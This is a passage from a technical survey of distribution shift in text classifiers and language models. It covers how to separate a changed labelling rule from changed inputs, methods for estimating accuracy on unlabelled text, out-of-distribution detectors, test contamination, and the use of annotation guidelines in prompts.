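The other two outcomes can mislead as well. A score that stays low may mean that the model needs more examples or different training settings, since Liu, Schwartz and Smith used at most 1,000 examples. A fall on the original test may mean only that the challenge set has lopsided labels. Liu, Schwartz and Smith mention one set in which every pair is a contradiction, so a model can succeed by always answering "contradiction". *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports the third pattern in a larger model, RoBERTa, on statements about tables. Training on a few hundred altered examples raised its scores on altered tests and lowered them on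 the original ones.

### Comparing the two rules on shared texts

If nobody can relabel the target texts, a developer may still be able to estimate the split from labels that already exist. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare the model's errors on inputs that are reasonably common in both source and target. They define a shared distribution,

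c(x) ∝ p_S(x) p_T(x) / [p_S(x) + p_T(x)],

which is high only where both p_S(x) and p_T(x) are high. The drop then splits into three parts:

1. The error on shared inputs with source labels, minus the source error. This is large if the shared inputs are harder than the source as a whole.
2. The error on shared inputs with target labels, minus the error on shared inputs with source labels. Only the rule differs here.
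3. The target error, minus the error on shared inputs with target labels. This is large if the model does badly on inputs that are rare or absent in the source.

The three parts add up to the whole drop because the intermediate terms cancel.

Nobody can sample from the shared distribution directly, so Cai and colleagues reweight the data they have. They train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. With equal numbers of each, let g(x) be its estimate of the probability that x came from the target. The ratio c(x)/p_S(x) is proportional to g(x), and c(x)/p_T(x) is proportional to 1 − g(x), so each source example gets the weight g(x) and each target example gets 1 − g(x). The weighted error rates in the two datasets estimate the two middle quantities.

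They tested the method on census data, predicting whether a person has a job. They arranged the change in each case, so they knew what it was. The figures are percentage points of lost accuracy, with standard errors of about one point or less.

| Training data → target | Harder shared inputs | Changed rule | Inputs rare or absent in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, education left out → Maryland | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
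| People up to 25 only → general population | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Too many people up to 25 → general population | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |

In the first row, education is an omitted variable. Marylanders are better educated on average, so people who look alike on the other inputs have different chances of being employed in the two states. When Cai and colleagues added education to the inputs and retrained the model on West Virginia, its accuracy in Maryland rose from 61% to 70%. In the third row, reweighting the training data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

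### Why the method is harder to use on text

The comparison depends on overlap between the two collections of text, which may be small. Suppose the second classifier is 99% sure that 980 of 1,000 source comments came from the source, and is undecided about the other 20. The 980 comments have a total weight of 9.8, and the 20 have a total weight of 10. About half of the source estimate depends on those 20 comments, which are probably short and unusual.

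Poor overlap also biases the result toward input shift. Texts found only in the target data have no source labeling rule to compare with, so the method attributes the extra errors on them to a change in inputs. If a developer tests a software-review classifier on mascara reviews, nearly all of the drop could end up in the third part, even if the two groups of annotators had different standards. Cai and colleagues note that the decomposition is invalid when there is no overlap at all. It also requires a score averaged over examples, so it does not apply directly to F1.

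A developer could get more overlap by comparing texts in a model's internal representation, where different sentences can lie close together. But the part of the drop that seems to come from the rule may then come from the model. Cai and colleagues compared two classifiers of satellite images on the same data. One was trained in the ordinary way, and the other, DANN, was trained to make source and target images hard to tell apart in its representation.

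| Classifier | Harder shared inputs | Changed rule, given the representation | Inputs rare or absent in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| DANN | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |

Both models lost about seven points on the same images and labels, so the 5.3 points cannot come from a change in how people labelled images. DANN's representation had probably lost details the model needed to apply one rule to both periods. A large "rule" component measured this way can therefore reflect a weakness in the model.

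In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) divide a drop in score among the changes using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each change's effect over every order in which the changes could occur. For the toxicity filter, the change of rule lowers the score by nine points if the texts change first and by perhaps one point if the rule changes first, so its Shapley value would be five. This treats the two changes evenly, but five points is not the net number of errors on player chat that are due to the change of rule.

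### How often the rule is the larger part

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied Cai and colleagues' method to tables of census, taxi and traffic-accident data. Their collection of tests, WhyShift, includes 169 pairs of source and target in which accuracy fell by more than eight points. In the introduction, they attribute the drop mainly to a change in the rule in 80% of these pairs, but in a later section they report that this change explains over half the drop in 87.2%. They do not explain the difference, but under either figure a change in the rule accounts for most of the drop in a clear majority of pairs.

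| Data | Source → target | Drop in accuracy | Share due to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips | New York → Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% |
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% |
| Traffic accidents | California → Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% |
| Public health insurance | 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% |
| Income | Mostly younger → mostly older Californians | 11.2 points | 0% |

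The researchers created the covariate shift in the last row for comparison. Most of the other shifts are from one place to another, so the 80% is not an estimate for tabular data in general. On five popular datasets split by sex and race, a model trained on the largest group did nearly as well on the smallest group as a model trained on the smallest group itself, which suggests that mostly the same rule held for both.

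Liu, Wang and colleagues think missing variables explain the high share. They conjecture, but did not measure, that strong changes in the rule are less likely in language because a text usually contains most of the information needed to label it. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) likewise describes input shifts as dominant in language, but all 7,650 of its shifts are tabular.

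The conjecture is plausible for Yelp reviews, where classifiers lost accuracy slowly over time. It is less convincing for abuse detection, where labels depend on annotators' guidelines that are not in the post, and for questions about current facts, where the answer depends on a date that is often not in the question.

Nobody appears to have published a count like WhyShift's for text. It would need many pairs of datasets and, because overlap is often poor, probably relabelling too. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proposes tests that need less data. They only detect whether either kind of change has seriously harmed any sizeable subgroup, so they don't measure how much of a drop each kind explains.

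### From observed pattern to verdict

The table summarizes the checks. Each verdict applies to a group of errors, so a single drop in score can include all three. "Source-style labels" are labels that people give to target texts by following the source guidelines.

| Observed pattern | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers match the source-style labels but not the target's own | Expected failure | A perfect learner of the source rule would give the same answers |
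| Careful readers with the same input disagree, and the model gives the majority label | Expected failure | No answer would be right more often |
| People succeed only when they see context that the model did not receive | Expected failure, if the model gives the best answer its input allows | The input does not determine the label |
| The answers are wrong under both sets of labels, readers agree, and the source has plenty of similar texts that rule out a shortcut | Failure of the model | It had the information and the examples it needed |
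| The same, but the source has few similar texts or also fits a shortcut | Undetermined | The model is unfit for these texts, but the source data may not have been enough to learn from |
| Further training on target examples raises the score under both sets of labels | Undetermined | The model can learn these cases, but the source may have lacked them |
| Further training raises the score under the target's own labels and lowers it under source-style labels | Expected failure, for the answers that changed from the source-style label to the target's | The model had followed the source rule and then learned a new one |
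| Further training raises the target score, and nobody has relabelled the texts | Undetermined | The model may have learned missing cases or a new convention |
| Source and target texts hardly overlap, and there are no source-style labels | Undetermined | There are too few shared texts to compare the rules |

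## Estimating performance on unlabelled text

Most of these checks need labels for the target texts, which developers often lack. When a developer deploys a classifier on a new site, for example, the only data from that site may be unlabelled comments. Several methods estimate the classifier's accuracy there from labelled source data and unlabelled target texts. Each relies on an assumption that some part of the relation between texts and labels stayed the same, because unlabelled texts do not show how people would label them.

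### Weighting the source errors

Importance weighting relies on the fact that, under covariate shift, the target error is the source average of error times density ratio. Take the earlier classifier that was 98% accurate on a common type of text and 60% accurate on a rare type. If the target is an even mix of the two, the estimated accuracy is

0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 60% = 79%.

The developer needs labels only for source texts, and the estimate is right if both accuracies carry over to the target.

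Now suppose that there are two possible labels and that the target's annotators reverse 20% of them in the common type, independently of the classifier's errors. The classifier is then right about a common text if it was right before and the label is unchanged, or if it was wrong before and the label is reversed:

0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 2% = 78.8%.

The true accuracy on the target is about 69%, ten points below the estimate. The texts are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to detect the difference.

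A version for label shift weights each source error by its class's proportion in the target data divided by that class's proportion in the source data. The developer can estimate the target proportions from the classifier's predictions.

### Two targets with the same texts

The problem extends beyond weighting. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) considers a developer who knows the whole source distribution and the exact distribution of target texts. It proves that this developer can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target texts only if the data and the assumptions together allow a single labelling rule for those texts.

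To prove this, suppose that two rules, A and B, are both still possible and differ on some target texts. Take a classifier that gives each of those texts a label that is less probable under A than under B. It makes more errors if A is true than if B is true, but the developer has the same data either way. Any method must therefore give the same estimate in both cases, and that estimate is wrong in at least one of them.

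The theorem applies to methods that must work for every classifier. A particular classifier's accuracy can stay the same after the rule changes, if equal numbers of its answers become right and become wrong. But the developer could not tell from the texts whether this had happened.

Even knowing that the change is either covariate shift or label shift is not enough to estimate performance. In the earlier example of short and long reviews, either shift could produce a target in which 45% of the reviews are short. The table gives the accuracy of two simple classifiers.

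| | Calls short reviews positive and long ones negative | Calls every review positive |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 70% | 60% |
| Target, if the change is covariate shift | 69% | 58% |
| Target, if the change is label shift | 71% | 48% |

Garg and colleagues make the same point with two overlapping bell curves. Their derivation contains a sign error, and their claim that the two assumptions give different errors for every classifier is slightly too strong. When the two source classes are equally common, a cut-off halfway between the curves has the same error under both assumptions. The impossibility result still holds, because it requires only one classifier for which the errors differ.

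Ben-David and colleagues had found a similar problem in training. They describe pairs of tasks in which a learner sees exactly the same data, but weighting the source examples greatly improves the result in one task and makes it much worse in the other. Besides covariate shift, they studied the assumptions that the source and target inputs are similar and that some classifier in the model class does well on both source and target data. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), covariate shift cannot replace either of these assumptions and is redundant when both hold. Without target labels, the developer can check whether the inputs are similar, but not whether any classifier does well on both source and target data.

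### Confidence thresholds

Garg and colleagues also propose a practical method, average thresholded confidence, which uses the probabilities that a classifier assigns to its answers:

1. Record the classifier's highest probability for each text in a held-out source sample.
2. Choose a threshold so that the share of these texts below it equals the classifier's error rate on the sample.
3. Take the share of target texts below the same threshold as the estimated target error.

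The toxicity filter from the previous section was 92% accurate on newspaper comments, so the threshold would be set so that 8% of them fell below it. If 13% of the player chat fell below the threshold, the estimated accuracy would be 87%. This matches the filter's score under the newspaper's guidelines, but it scored 78% under the games company's guidelines. The probabilities depend only on the filter and the messages, so the method gives the same estimate for both sets of labels.

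The texts below the threshold do not have to be the ones that the classifier gets wrong. The error in the estimate is

share below threshold − error rate = share right but below − share wrong but above.

Step 2 makes the two terms on the right equal in the source, and the method assumes that they stay equal in the target. If the rule changes, they can become unequal because some of the classifier's confident answers are now wrong.

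Garg and colleagues analyse a simple case in which the balance holds. The input has one feature that always indicates the right label and another that, like a shortcut, usually does. A classifier that uses both makes errors only where they conflict, and it is also least confident there. If these conflicts are more common in the target but otherwise the same, the estimate converges to the true accuracy as the source sample grows. But if the reliable feature is weaker in the target, the method overestimates accuracy.

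They tested several methods on text with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. One task was to predict the star ratings of Amazon reviews by reviewers who were not in the training data. The other was to identify toxic comments in CivilComments, with the test comments sorted by which demographic groups they mentioned. The table shows the average gap between estimated and true accuracy. In all cases, the researchers first used source data to rescale the classifier's confidence.

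| Method | Amazon | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | 1.6 points | 7.1 points |
| Average confidence, taken as the accuracy | 2.4 points | 11.0 points |
| Source accuracy, adjusted by the change in average confidence | 2.3 points | 11.0 points |
| Importance weighting by level of confidence | 2.3 points | 10.8 points |
| Agreement between two separately trained models | 17.9 points | 16.7 points |

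Thresholds gave the best estimates on both tasks, though on Amazon they were less than a point better than average confidence. An average error of seven points on CivilComments is larger than many drops a developer would want to detect. Garg and colleagues claim that their estimates are two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, but that figure comes mainly from images. Even on images, the average error was about 7 to 20 points when the target contained subpopulations absent from the source.

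In both text tasks, the source and target came from the same dataset. New reviewers may assign star ratings a little differently, but neither task tests how the method performs when annotators get new guidelines.

### When a few features and the label change together

Covariate shift and label shift each allow only one kind of change. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, propose a broader assumption called sparse joint shift. The label and a small number of features may change together in any way, but the distribution of the remaining features, given that label and those few features, has to stay the same:

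p_S(other features | changed features, y) = p_T(other features | changed features, y).

If no features change, this is label shift. It also covers covariate shift in which only a few features change.

The method searches for weights that depend only on the label and a few features, and that make the weighted source data match the unlabelled target data as closely as possible. It estimates the target error by applying these weights to the classifier's errors on the source data, and reports the chosen features as an explanation of the change. The unlabelled data identify the right weights only if the remaining features differ enough between classes, and the method cannot work if more than half of the features may change.

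Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that predicts whether a person will test positive for COVID-19. They arranged the data so that 40% of both younger and older people tested positive in the source data, compared with 50% of younger and 80% of older people in the target data. The classifier's accuracy changed by 15.5 points. Their method estimated a change of 16.7 points, compared with 26.3 for a method that assumes label shift and 1.6 for one that assumes covariate shift.

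They also tested two versions of the method on real differences between US states and between years. On employment data, the typical error was about 3 points, compared with 5.2 for both older methods. On insurance data, only one version did better than the label-shift method, with an error of 1.7 points against 2.1, while the other version had an error of 2.2.

All six datasets are tables, so there is no direct evidence about text. A developer could describe each comment by a few features, such as its length and topic, but would have to assume that comments with the same features and label have the same distribution of wording in the source and target.

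Sparse joint shift allows the labelling rule to change. This is consistent with the impossibility result because the method can detect such a change only if the distribution of the inputs also changes. In the COVID-19 example, more infections among older people would mean more older people with symptoms. But when a site rewrites its guidelines, people may post the same comments as before. If the target inputs have the same distribution as the source inputs, the method's conditions imply that the labels have not changed either.

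### Predicting the errors as well

Importance weighting can be inaccurate if the density ratios are wrong. A doubly robust estimator combines them with a second model, g(x), which predicts the probability that the classifier will get text x wrong. With w(x) for the density ratio, the estimate is

target error ≈ target average of g(x) + source average of w(x) × [actual error − g(x)].

The second term uses labelled source texts to correct the predictions. In the example with two types of text, suppose g(x) correctly predicts an error rate of 2% for the common type but predicts 30% for the rare one, where the true rate is 40%. The average prediction for an even mix is 16%. Rare texts make up 5% of the source and have a density ratio of 10, so the correction is

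0.05 × 10 × (40% − 30%) = 5 points.

The total is 21%, which again gives an accuracy of 79%. If g(x) had been right for both types, the correction would have averaged zero whatever the weights. The estimate is therefore right if either the predictions or the weights are right, which is why it is called doubly robust. This protects against estimation errors but not against a change in the labelling rule, so if annotators reverse 20% of the labels in the common type, the estimate is still 79%.

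Long texts cause a further difficulty, which *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) describes for language models. A developer has human ratings of an older model's answers and wants to know how people would rate a newer model's. The density ratio for an answer is the product of the ratios for its words or word fragments. If the new model gives each of 200 words a probability only 5% lower than the old model did, the whole answer becomes nearly 30,000 times less probable. Almost all the weights are then close to zero, so the correction disappears and only the predictions remain.

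Prediction-powered inference avoids the ratios. It has a second language model score the new answers, then adds the average difference between human and model scores on the old answers. Xiang and colleagues show that the result is biased if the scoring model makes different errors on the two sets. They instead weight the old answers to match the new ones as closely as possible in a numerical representation of meaning, and report more accurate estimates on simulated and real tasks. Their method assumes that raters judge both models' answers by the same standard, and that answers close together in the representation need similar corrections.

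### Information the estimator does not have

The covariate-shift assumption can hold for the full text and its context but fail for a model's representation, as it did for the classifier that ignored word order. Lin and colleagues show that an estimator can be biased even with unlimited data if source and target differ in something the representation leaves out.

The size of the bias is the source average of a product of two gaps. One is how much the predicted error would change if the estimator had the full text and context, and the other is how much the density ratio would change. Missing information therefore causes bias only if it affects both how often the model is wrong and which distribution the text comes from. Lin and colleagues use this to limit the bias:

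|bias| ≤ ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν.

For a classifier that always labels the earlier review "it doesn't run" negative, the change in the mix of products raised the error rate on that review from 14% to 86%. An estimator that doesn't use the product type will predict no change if the text is equally common in the source and the target.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for "it doesn't run" |
|---|---|---|
| σ | Typical error in predicting the model's loss from the available information | 0.347 |
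| ν | Typical size of the density ratio, using the available information | 1 |
| C_Y | How much of the remaining variation in the loss the missing information would explain | 0.778 |
| C_D | How much variation the missing information would add to the density ratio, relative to ν | 2.667 |
| ρ | Correlation between the two gaps | 1 |

The product is 0.72, exactly the 72 points by which the estimate is wrong. (Lin and colleagues define ρ as a squared correlation, but the inequality needs the correlation itself.)

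The developer can calculate σ and ν from the data, but nobody can estimate the other three quantities without the missing information. The developer therefore has to choose a value for the product of those three and add the resulting bias to the estimated error. In the example, a product of 0 leaves the estimate at 14%, 0.5 raises it to 31%, and the true value of about 2.07 raises it to 86%.

### GPT-4.1 on altered mathematics problems

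Lin and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on MATH, a collection of problems from high-school competitions. They used the original problems as the source and two altered versions as targets. MATH-P-Simple changes surface details such as the numbers, while MATH-P-Hard changes the reasoning a problem requires. They expected GPT-4.1's training data to include the original problems but not the altered ones.

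The doubly robust estimate was too optimistic for both altered versions, and more so for MATH-P-Hard. When Lin and colleagues used smaller models to represent the problems, they found almost no difference between MATH and MATH-P-Hard with most of them (ν² was close to 1), so the density ratios corrected for very little. Using GPT-4.1 itself for the representation captured much more of the difference. With Empath, a word list, the estimate of ν² was negative, which is impossible for an average of squares. Lin and colleagues suggest that this may reflect very poor overlap.

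This failure occurred even though arithmetic, and so the rule for correct answers, is the same in all three sets of problems. The representations did not capture a change in the problems. They may also not have captured whether GPT-4.1 had been trained on a problem, which cannot be determined from the text.

The worst-case estimate reached the true score once the researchers assumed strong enough missing variables. But they needed the target labels to find out how strong was enough, and a developer with those labels can measure the score directly.

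When there are no target labels, one suggestion is to hide some known features from the estimator and calculate how strong those features are. This gives a plausible range only if the unknown variables are no stronger than the known ones, and the developer cannot check this.

The best value for the assumed strength of the missing variables also varies greatly between tasks. Lin and colleagues trained models to minimise the worst-case error and tested them on labelled target data. The best value was about 0.8 on EmoBank, where the task was to predict how positive readers found a sentence, and about 0.06 on hate speech, with Reddit as the source and Gab as the target. In both cases, assuming much stronger missing variables made the models worse.

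### Why detectors of unusual text do not detect a changed rule

A developer might use a program that flags texts unlike the training data, instead of estimating accuracy. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, distinguish two changes that such a program might detect. In a background shift, the features that change are unrelated to the label, such as whether a review discusses films or books. In a semantic shift, the features that change help to predict the label, for example when news stories come from categories absent in training.

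Both are changes in the texts. A change in the labelling rule is neither, although the name "semantic shift" might suggest otherwise. If the newspaper's and the games company's annotators label the same chat messages, every detector gives each message the same score under both sets of guidelines.

Arora and colleagues compared two common detectors. One flags texts on which a classifier has low confidence. The other flags texts with high perplexity, meaning that a language model trained on the source texts assigns a low probability to their wording. The table shows how often each detector ranks a random target text as more unusual than a random source text, where 50% is chance. The last column gives the change in the classifier's accuracy where Arora and colleagues reported one.

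| Source → target | Main change | Perplexity | Low confidence | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) → business reviews (Yelp) | Background | 98.7% | 57.5% | +0.6 points |
| Inference pairs (SNLI → MNLI) | Background | 96.7% | 75.6% | −12.2 points |
| Five news categories → 36 others | Semantic | 60.2% | 78.9% | |
| MNLI → HANS | Background | 98.3% | 55.0% | |
| Film reviews (IMDB) → the same reviews, edited to reverse the sentiment | Semantic | 53.5% | 63.7% | |
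| MNLI → pairs that test antonyms | Semantic | 4.5% | 55.3% | |

Perplexity separated the first two pairs of datasets almost perfectly, but accuracy rose slightly in one case and fell by 12 points in the other. A detector can therefore show that texts differ without showing whether the classifier is less accurate on them.

Detectors can also miss changes that matter. Low confidence was barely better than chance at detecting HANS examples, which fits Arora and colleagues' explanation that a model relying on a shortcut is confident even where the shortcut fails. For the same reason, a confidence threshold would probably overestimate accuracy on HANS. Perplexity did far worse than chance at detecting the antonym pairs because the two sentences in each pair share many words, which makes them easy for a language model to predict.

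A developer needs some target labels to detect a changed rule, though perhaps only a few. In the example where annotators reversed 20% of the labels in the common type, the developer could collect target labels for 50 texts of that type. The classifier would get about one of them wrong if the rule had stayed the same, and about 11 if it had changed.

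## Language models with undisclosed training data and written instructions

The checks so far compare the target with a source that the developer can inspect. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) likewise defines shift starting from a labelled sample of the training distribution. Someone who asks a large language model whether a comment is toxic usually has no such sample. The company behind the model may not have published its training data, and may never have trained it on that task.

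### What counts as the source

Companies train these models in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. In fine-tuning, it learns from a smaller set of examples, such as prompts paired with good replies. A user then writes a prompt, which may contain instructions, worked examples and the text to label.

Hupkes and colleagues classify experiments by the stages between which the data change.

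| Data that differ | Typical experiment | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test | Train a model from scratch, then test it on other data | The model or its training method |
| Fine-tuning and test | Fine-tune a pretrained model on one dataset and test it on another | The fine-tuning method |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Fine-tune on a new task and test on similar data | The pretraining method |
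| Pretraining and test | Prompt a pretrained model directly | The pretrained model |

A fifth category covers experiments with more than one of these shifts. The same test can be out-of-distribution for one training stage but not for another. For example, player chat may be absent from a model's fine-tuning data but common in its pretraining data.

The source labelling rule is equally hard to identify. Pretraining data contain many standards for what is toxic, from strict school rules to lenient forums. If k stands for one of these standards, the nearest equivalent of a source rule is a mixture:

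p(y|x, prompt) = Σ_k p(k|x, prompt) p_k(y|x).

Suppose the prompt asks only "Is this comment toxic?", and three quarters of the mixture's weight falls on standards that allow mild insults. A perfect learner of the mixture would give a mild insult a 25% probability of being toxic. If the prompt includes the site's strict guidelines, nearly all the weight should move to the strict standard. This is an idealisation, because nobody can list the standards or measure their weights, but it explains why a prompted model may have no single source rule that could stay the same or change in the target data.

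### Shifts that researchers assume

Hupkes and colleagues use the term "assumed shift" for studies that claim to test generalisation but do not check how the test data relate to the training data. One of their examples is BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks. Its creators designed some of the tasks to measure generalisation in models whose training data were not public. Hupkes and colleagues found that the share of such studies had grown in the years before their review, mostly in experiments that test a pretrained model directly, and they consider this a step in the wrong direction.

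The practice continued after their review. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) states that it assumes its two out-of-distribution benchmarks are new to the models. *aiXamine* (2025) tests language models on 9,592 sentences based on the SST-2 film reviews, some with single words replaced ("do" becomes "doth") and others paraphrased in a different style. It treats these altered sentences as outside the training distribution. But any web text collection large enough to train a language model almost certainly includes Shakespeare, so "doth" is probably rare in the training distribution rather than absent from it.

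When a study tests a language model with undisclosed training data and written instructions, neither part of the covariate-shift assumption is secure. The texts may not be new to the model, and nobody has compared the labels with a source labeling rule. A low score shows that the model does badly on these texts, but not that a change in the texts is the cause.

Hupkes and colleagues suggest learning from experiments on people, whose earlier experience researchers also cannot control. For example, psychologists ask participants to inflect invented words, and can be nearly certain that the participants have never inflected those words. Researchers can be less sure of this with a language model, because it may have trained on the published experiment.

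### Test items in the training data

If the training data include some of the test questions with their answers, a model can score well by remembering them. Suppose it answers 70% of new questions correctly on each of two tests. It has seen 30% of the questions in the first test and gets 98% of those right, so its score there is

0.3 × 98% + 0.7 × 70% = 78.4%.

The model scores 70% on the second test, where every question is new, 8.4 points lower than on the first. It is equally good at new questions from both tests, so the drop is not a failure to generalise, though it looks like one.

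Leaked questions in the target test have the opposite effect. If the model answers only 60% of new target questions correctly but has seen 30% of the test, it scores 71.4%. This is higher than its 70% on an uncontaminated source test, even though its accuracy on new questions has dropped by ten points.

A model that has memorized a dataset's answers has also memorized its labelling conventions. If a model reproduces an odd convention that its instructions don't mention, it may have seen the labels in training, so its high score does not show that it inferred the rule.

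Researchers with access to the training data can search it for word sequences that also appear in the test. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, point out that this finds exact and near-exact copies but can miss paraphrases. They also cite a 2025 study by Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, in which reading comprehension fell by up to 70% as passages diverged from the versions in the pretraining data. Such a drop could mean the earlier scores depended partly on familiarity with the passages.

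### Measuring shift in users' prompts

Even if the pretraining data are secret, researchers can compare two models that share them. Seegmiller and Preum do this in their LENS framework. They fine-tune one copy of a pretrained model on prompts from one period or group of users and another copy on prompts from the target period or group, then compare the copies' replies to new target prompts. Since both copies had the same pretraining, differences between them should come from the fine-tuning data.

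The prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024. Seegmiller and Preum kept about 479,000 English prompts with their first replies and divided them in three ways:

- by time, into twelve equal parts that they call months;
- by user group, according to how early people started using the service and how many prompts they sent per day;
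- by location, into nine cities, states and regions.

The study had 192 source-target pairs. It fine-tuned Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each of 27 source datasets, producing 81 models, and compared each with a reference model, called the oracle, trained on target prompts. For 100 prompts in each pair, GPT-4o judged which of the two replies was better.

The main measure of the difference between source and target prompts, among several used, was MAUVE. It groups similar prompts using the model's internal representation and compares how common each group is in the two samples. The score is near 1 when the samples are very similar and near 0 when they hardly overlap.

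| | Time | User group | Location | Random samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of prompts (MAUVE) | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| Source model's reply lost | 44% | 87% | 88% | |
| Source model's reply won | 37% | 2% | 1% | |
| Tie | 16% | 9% | 9% | |

Perplexity barely distinguished most of these shifts from random sampling. Seegmiller and Preum suggest that the models were pretrained on so much text that few prompts had high perplexity. Prompts can therefore be new relative to the fine-tuning data without being new to the model.

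A loss rate measures only how often one reply was worse than another, not how much worse, so the average loss rate of 73% does not by itself show the large drop in performance that Seegmiller and Preum describe. If the two models in the time comparison had been equally good, each would have lost about 41% of the comparisons, so a loss rate of 44% is only slightly worse.

The losses between user groups and locations are much larger, and differences in the prompts alone do not explain them. Prompts from different user groups were more alike than prompts from different periods, yet the loss rate between user groups was twice as high. The reference models may explain part of this difference. For a target in month 5, the reference model trained on months 0 to 5, so only about a sixth of its data came from the target month. If the source model trained on months 0 to 2, about half of the reference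 model's data came from those same months. For user groups and locations, all of the reference model's data came from the target.

Near-duplicate prompts may also have favoured the reference models. Seegmiller and Preum noticed that heavy users often reused a template with small changes. They removed identical prompts and kept the reference models' training data separate from the test prompts, but a reference model could still have been trained on a near copy of a test prompt.

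Better training replies for some groups cannot explain the high average. Every user group and location served as both source and target, so a model with generally better training would beat its rivals on its own group's prompts, but they would lose to it about as often on theirs, and the two effects would roughly cancel in the average. The models did better on prompts from their own group, but the experiment does not show how much of that advantage would carry over to new users in the same group.

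### Whether the best reply stayed the same

Seegmiller and Preum describe the change in prompts as a type of covariate shift, which requires the best reply to any given prompt to be the same in the source and the target. They did not test that requirement, and their design has two separate standards for replies.

The replies in the training data came from various OpenAI models. Seegmiller and Preum did not restrict the data to one of them, so the same prompt could have received a different kind of reply in another month or from a user who chose a different model. The rule that models learned from this data may therefore have changed along with the prompts.

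The second standard is GPT-4o's judgement. GPT-4o used the same instructions throughout and received no information about the date, the user's location or the user group, so its rule for choosing between replies stayed the same by design, whatever the users wanted. For example, people in Paris and California need different answers when they ask which documents they need to rent a flat, but if they sent the same prompt and got the same pair of replies, GPT-4o had no basis for preferring a different reply for each.

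The loss rates are therefore evidence about which replies GPT-4o prefers, not about whether users' needs changed. They also compare a source model with one that was trained on target prompts. The previous checks can't determine what such a result means, because the source data may not have been enough to learn from. All three pretrained models are fairly small, and each copy was fine-tuned on only 5,000 to 10,000 prompts, so the results provide little evidence about how larger general-purpose assistants handle new users.

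### Reasonable answers that count as wrong

Ordinary language tasks have conventions that a prompt may not mention. *GoLLIE* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2023) compares two datasets for finding names and other entities in news text. ACE05 labels pronouns as persons and CoNLL03 does not, so for "Maria said she was leaving", the right answer is "Maria" and "she" in ACE05 but only "Maria" in CoNLL03.

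If a prompt says only "List the persons", a model cannot determine which convention applies. The answer "Maria" gets full marks on CoNLL03, but on ACE05 it includes only one of the two persons and has an F1 score of 67%. The lower score on ACE05 is therefore an expected failure and does not show whether the model understands the sentence.

Such conventions complicate comparisons between fine-tuned and prompted models. An early example is BOSS, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2023. According to *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), it covers sentiment, toxicity, textual inference, named entities and question answering, with one large source dataset and three target datasets for each task. For models from 2023 or earlier, *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024) reports that those with higher scores on the source data tended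 to score higher on the targets, and that fine-tuning could make domain-specific models more robust.

Dividing the datasets into source and target makes sense for a model fine-tuned on the source dataset, such as Amazon reviews for sentiment. A prompted model has not been fine-tuned on the Amazon reviews, so they are not its source in the same sense, and its pretraining data may include any of the four datasets. Seegmiller and Preum list BOSS among the evaluations that assume a shift instead of measuring it.

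A fine-tuned model also learns the source dataset's conventions from many labelled examples, while a prompted model has only the prompt. Part of the fine-tuned model's lead on the source test may therefore come from knowing those conventions. If a target dataset has different conventions, that knowledge becomes a handicap, and the prompted model may catch up without being any better at the task.

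### Annotation guidelines in the prompt

A developer can remove much of this ambiguity by giving the model the instructions that the annotators received. A change in the labelling rule then becomes a change in the input, as with the domain markers discussed earlier.

Written guidelines work only if the model follows them. Sainz and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 scored only about 20 F1 points on some domains even with definitions in its prompt, so they fine-tuned Code-LLaMA to use guidelines. Each training prompt defined the labels, gave examples of what to mark and then presented the text. To stop the model from just recognising datasets, they shuffled and removed labels, reworded definitions and sometimes replaced a label's name with a placeholder.

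GoLLIE is a model trained with annotation guidelines, mainly on news and biomedical text, and tested on datasets from other domains. On those datasets, the version with 7 billion parameters averaged 55.3 F1 points, compared with 42.3 for a model trained in the same way with only the label names. The guidelines made almost no difference on the datasets used for training (73.0 with them and 73.3 without), where both models could learn the conventions from labelled examples.

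The 13-point gain does not always come from instructions alone. Where a dataset had no public guidelines, Sainz and colleagues asked experts to write some based on labelled examples from its development data, so the experts had already used target labels to work out the rule.

The results for individual labels show why guidelines help with some and not others.

| Dataset and label | Guideline, in brief | F1 without guidelines | F1 with guidelines |
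|---|---|---|---|
| Films: trailer | A short promotional video for a film | 0.0 | 76.4 |
| Literature: writer | A person who creates literary works | 4.2 | 65.1 |
| Politics: political party | An organisation that competes in elections | 11.2 | 34.9 |
| Science: scientist | A person with expert knowledge of a natural science | 2.1 | 5.8 |
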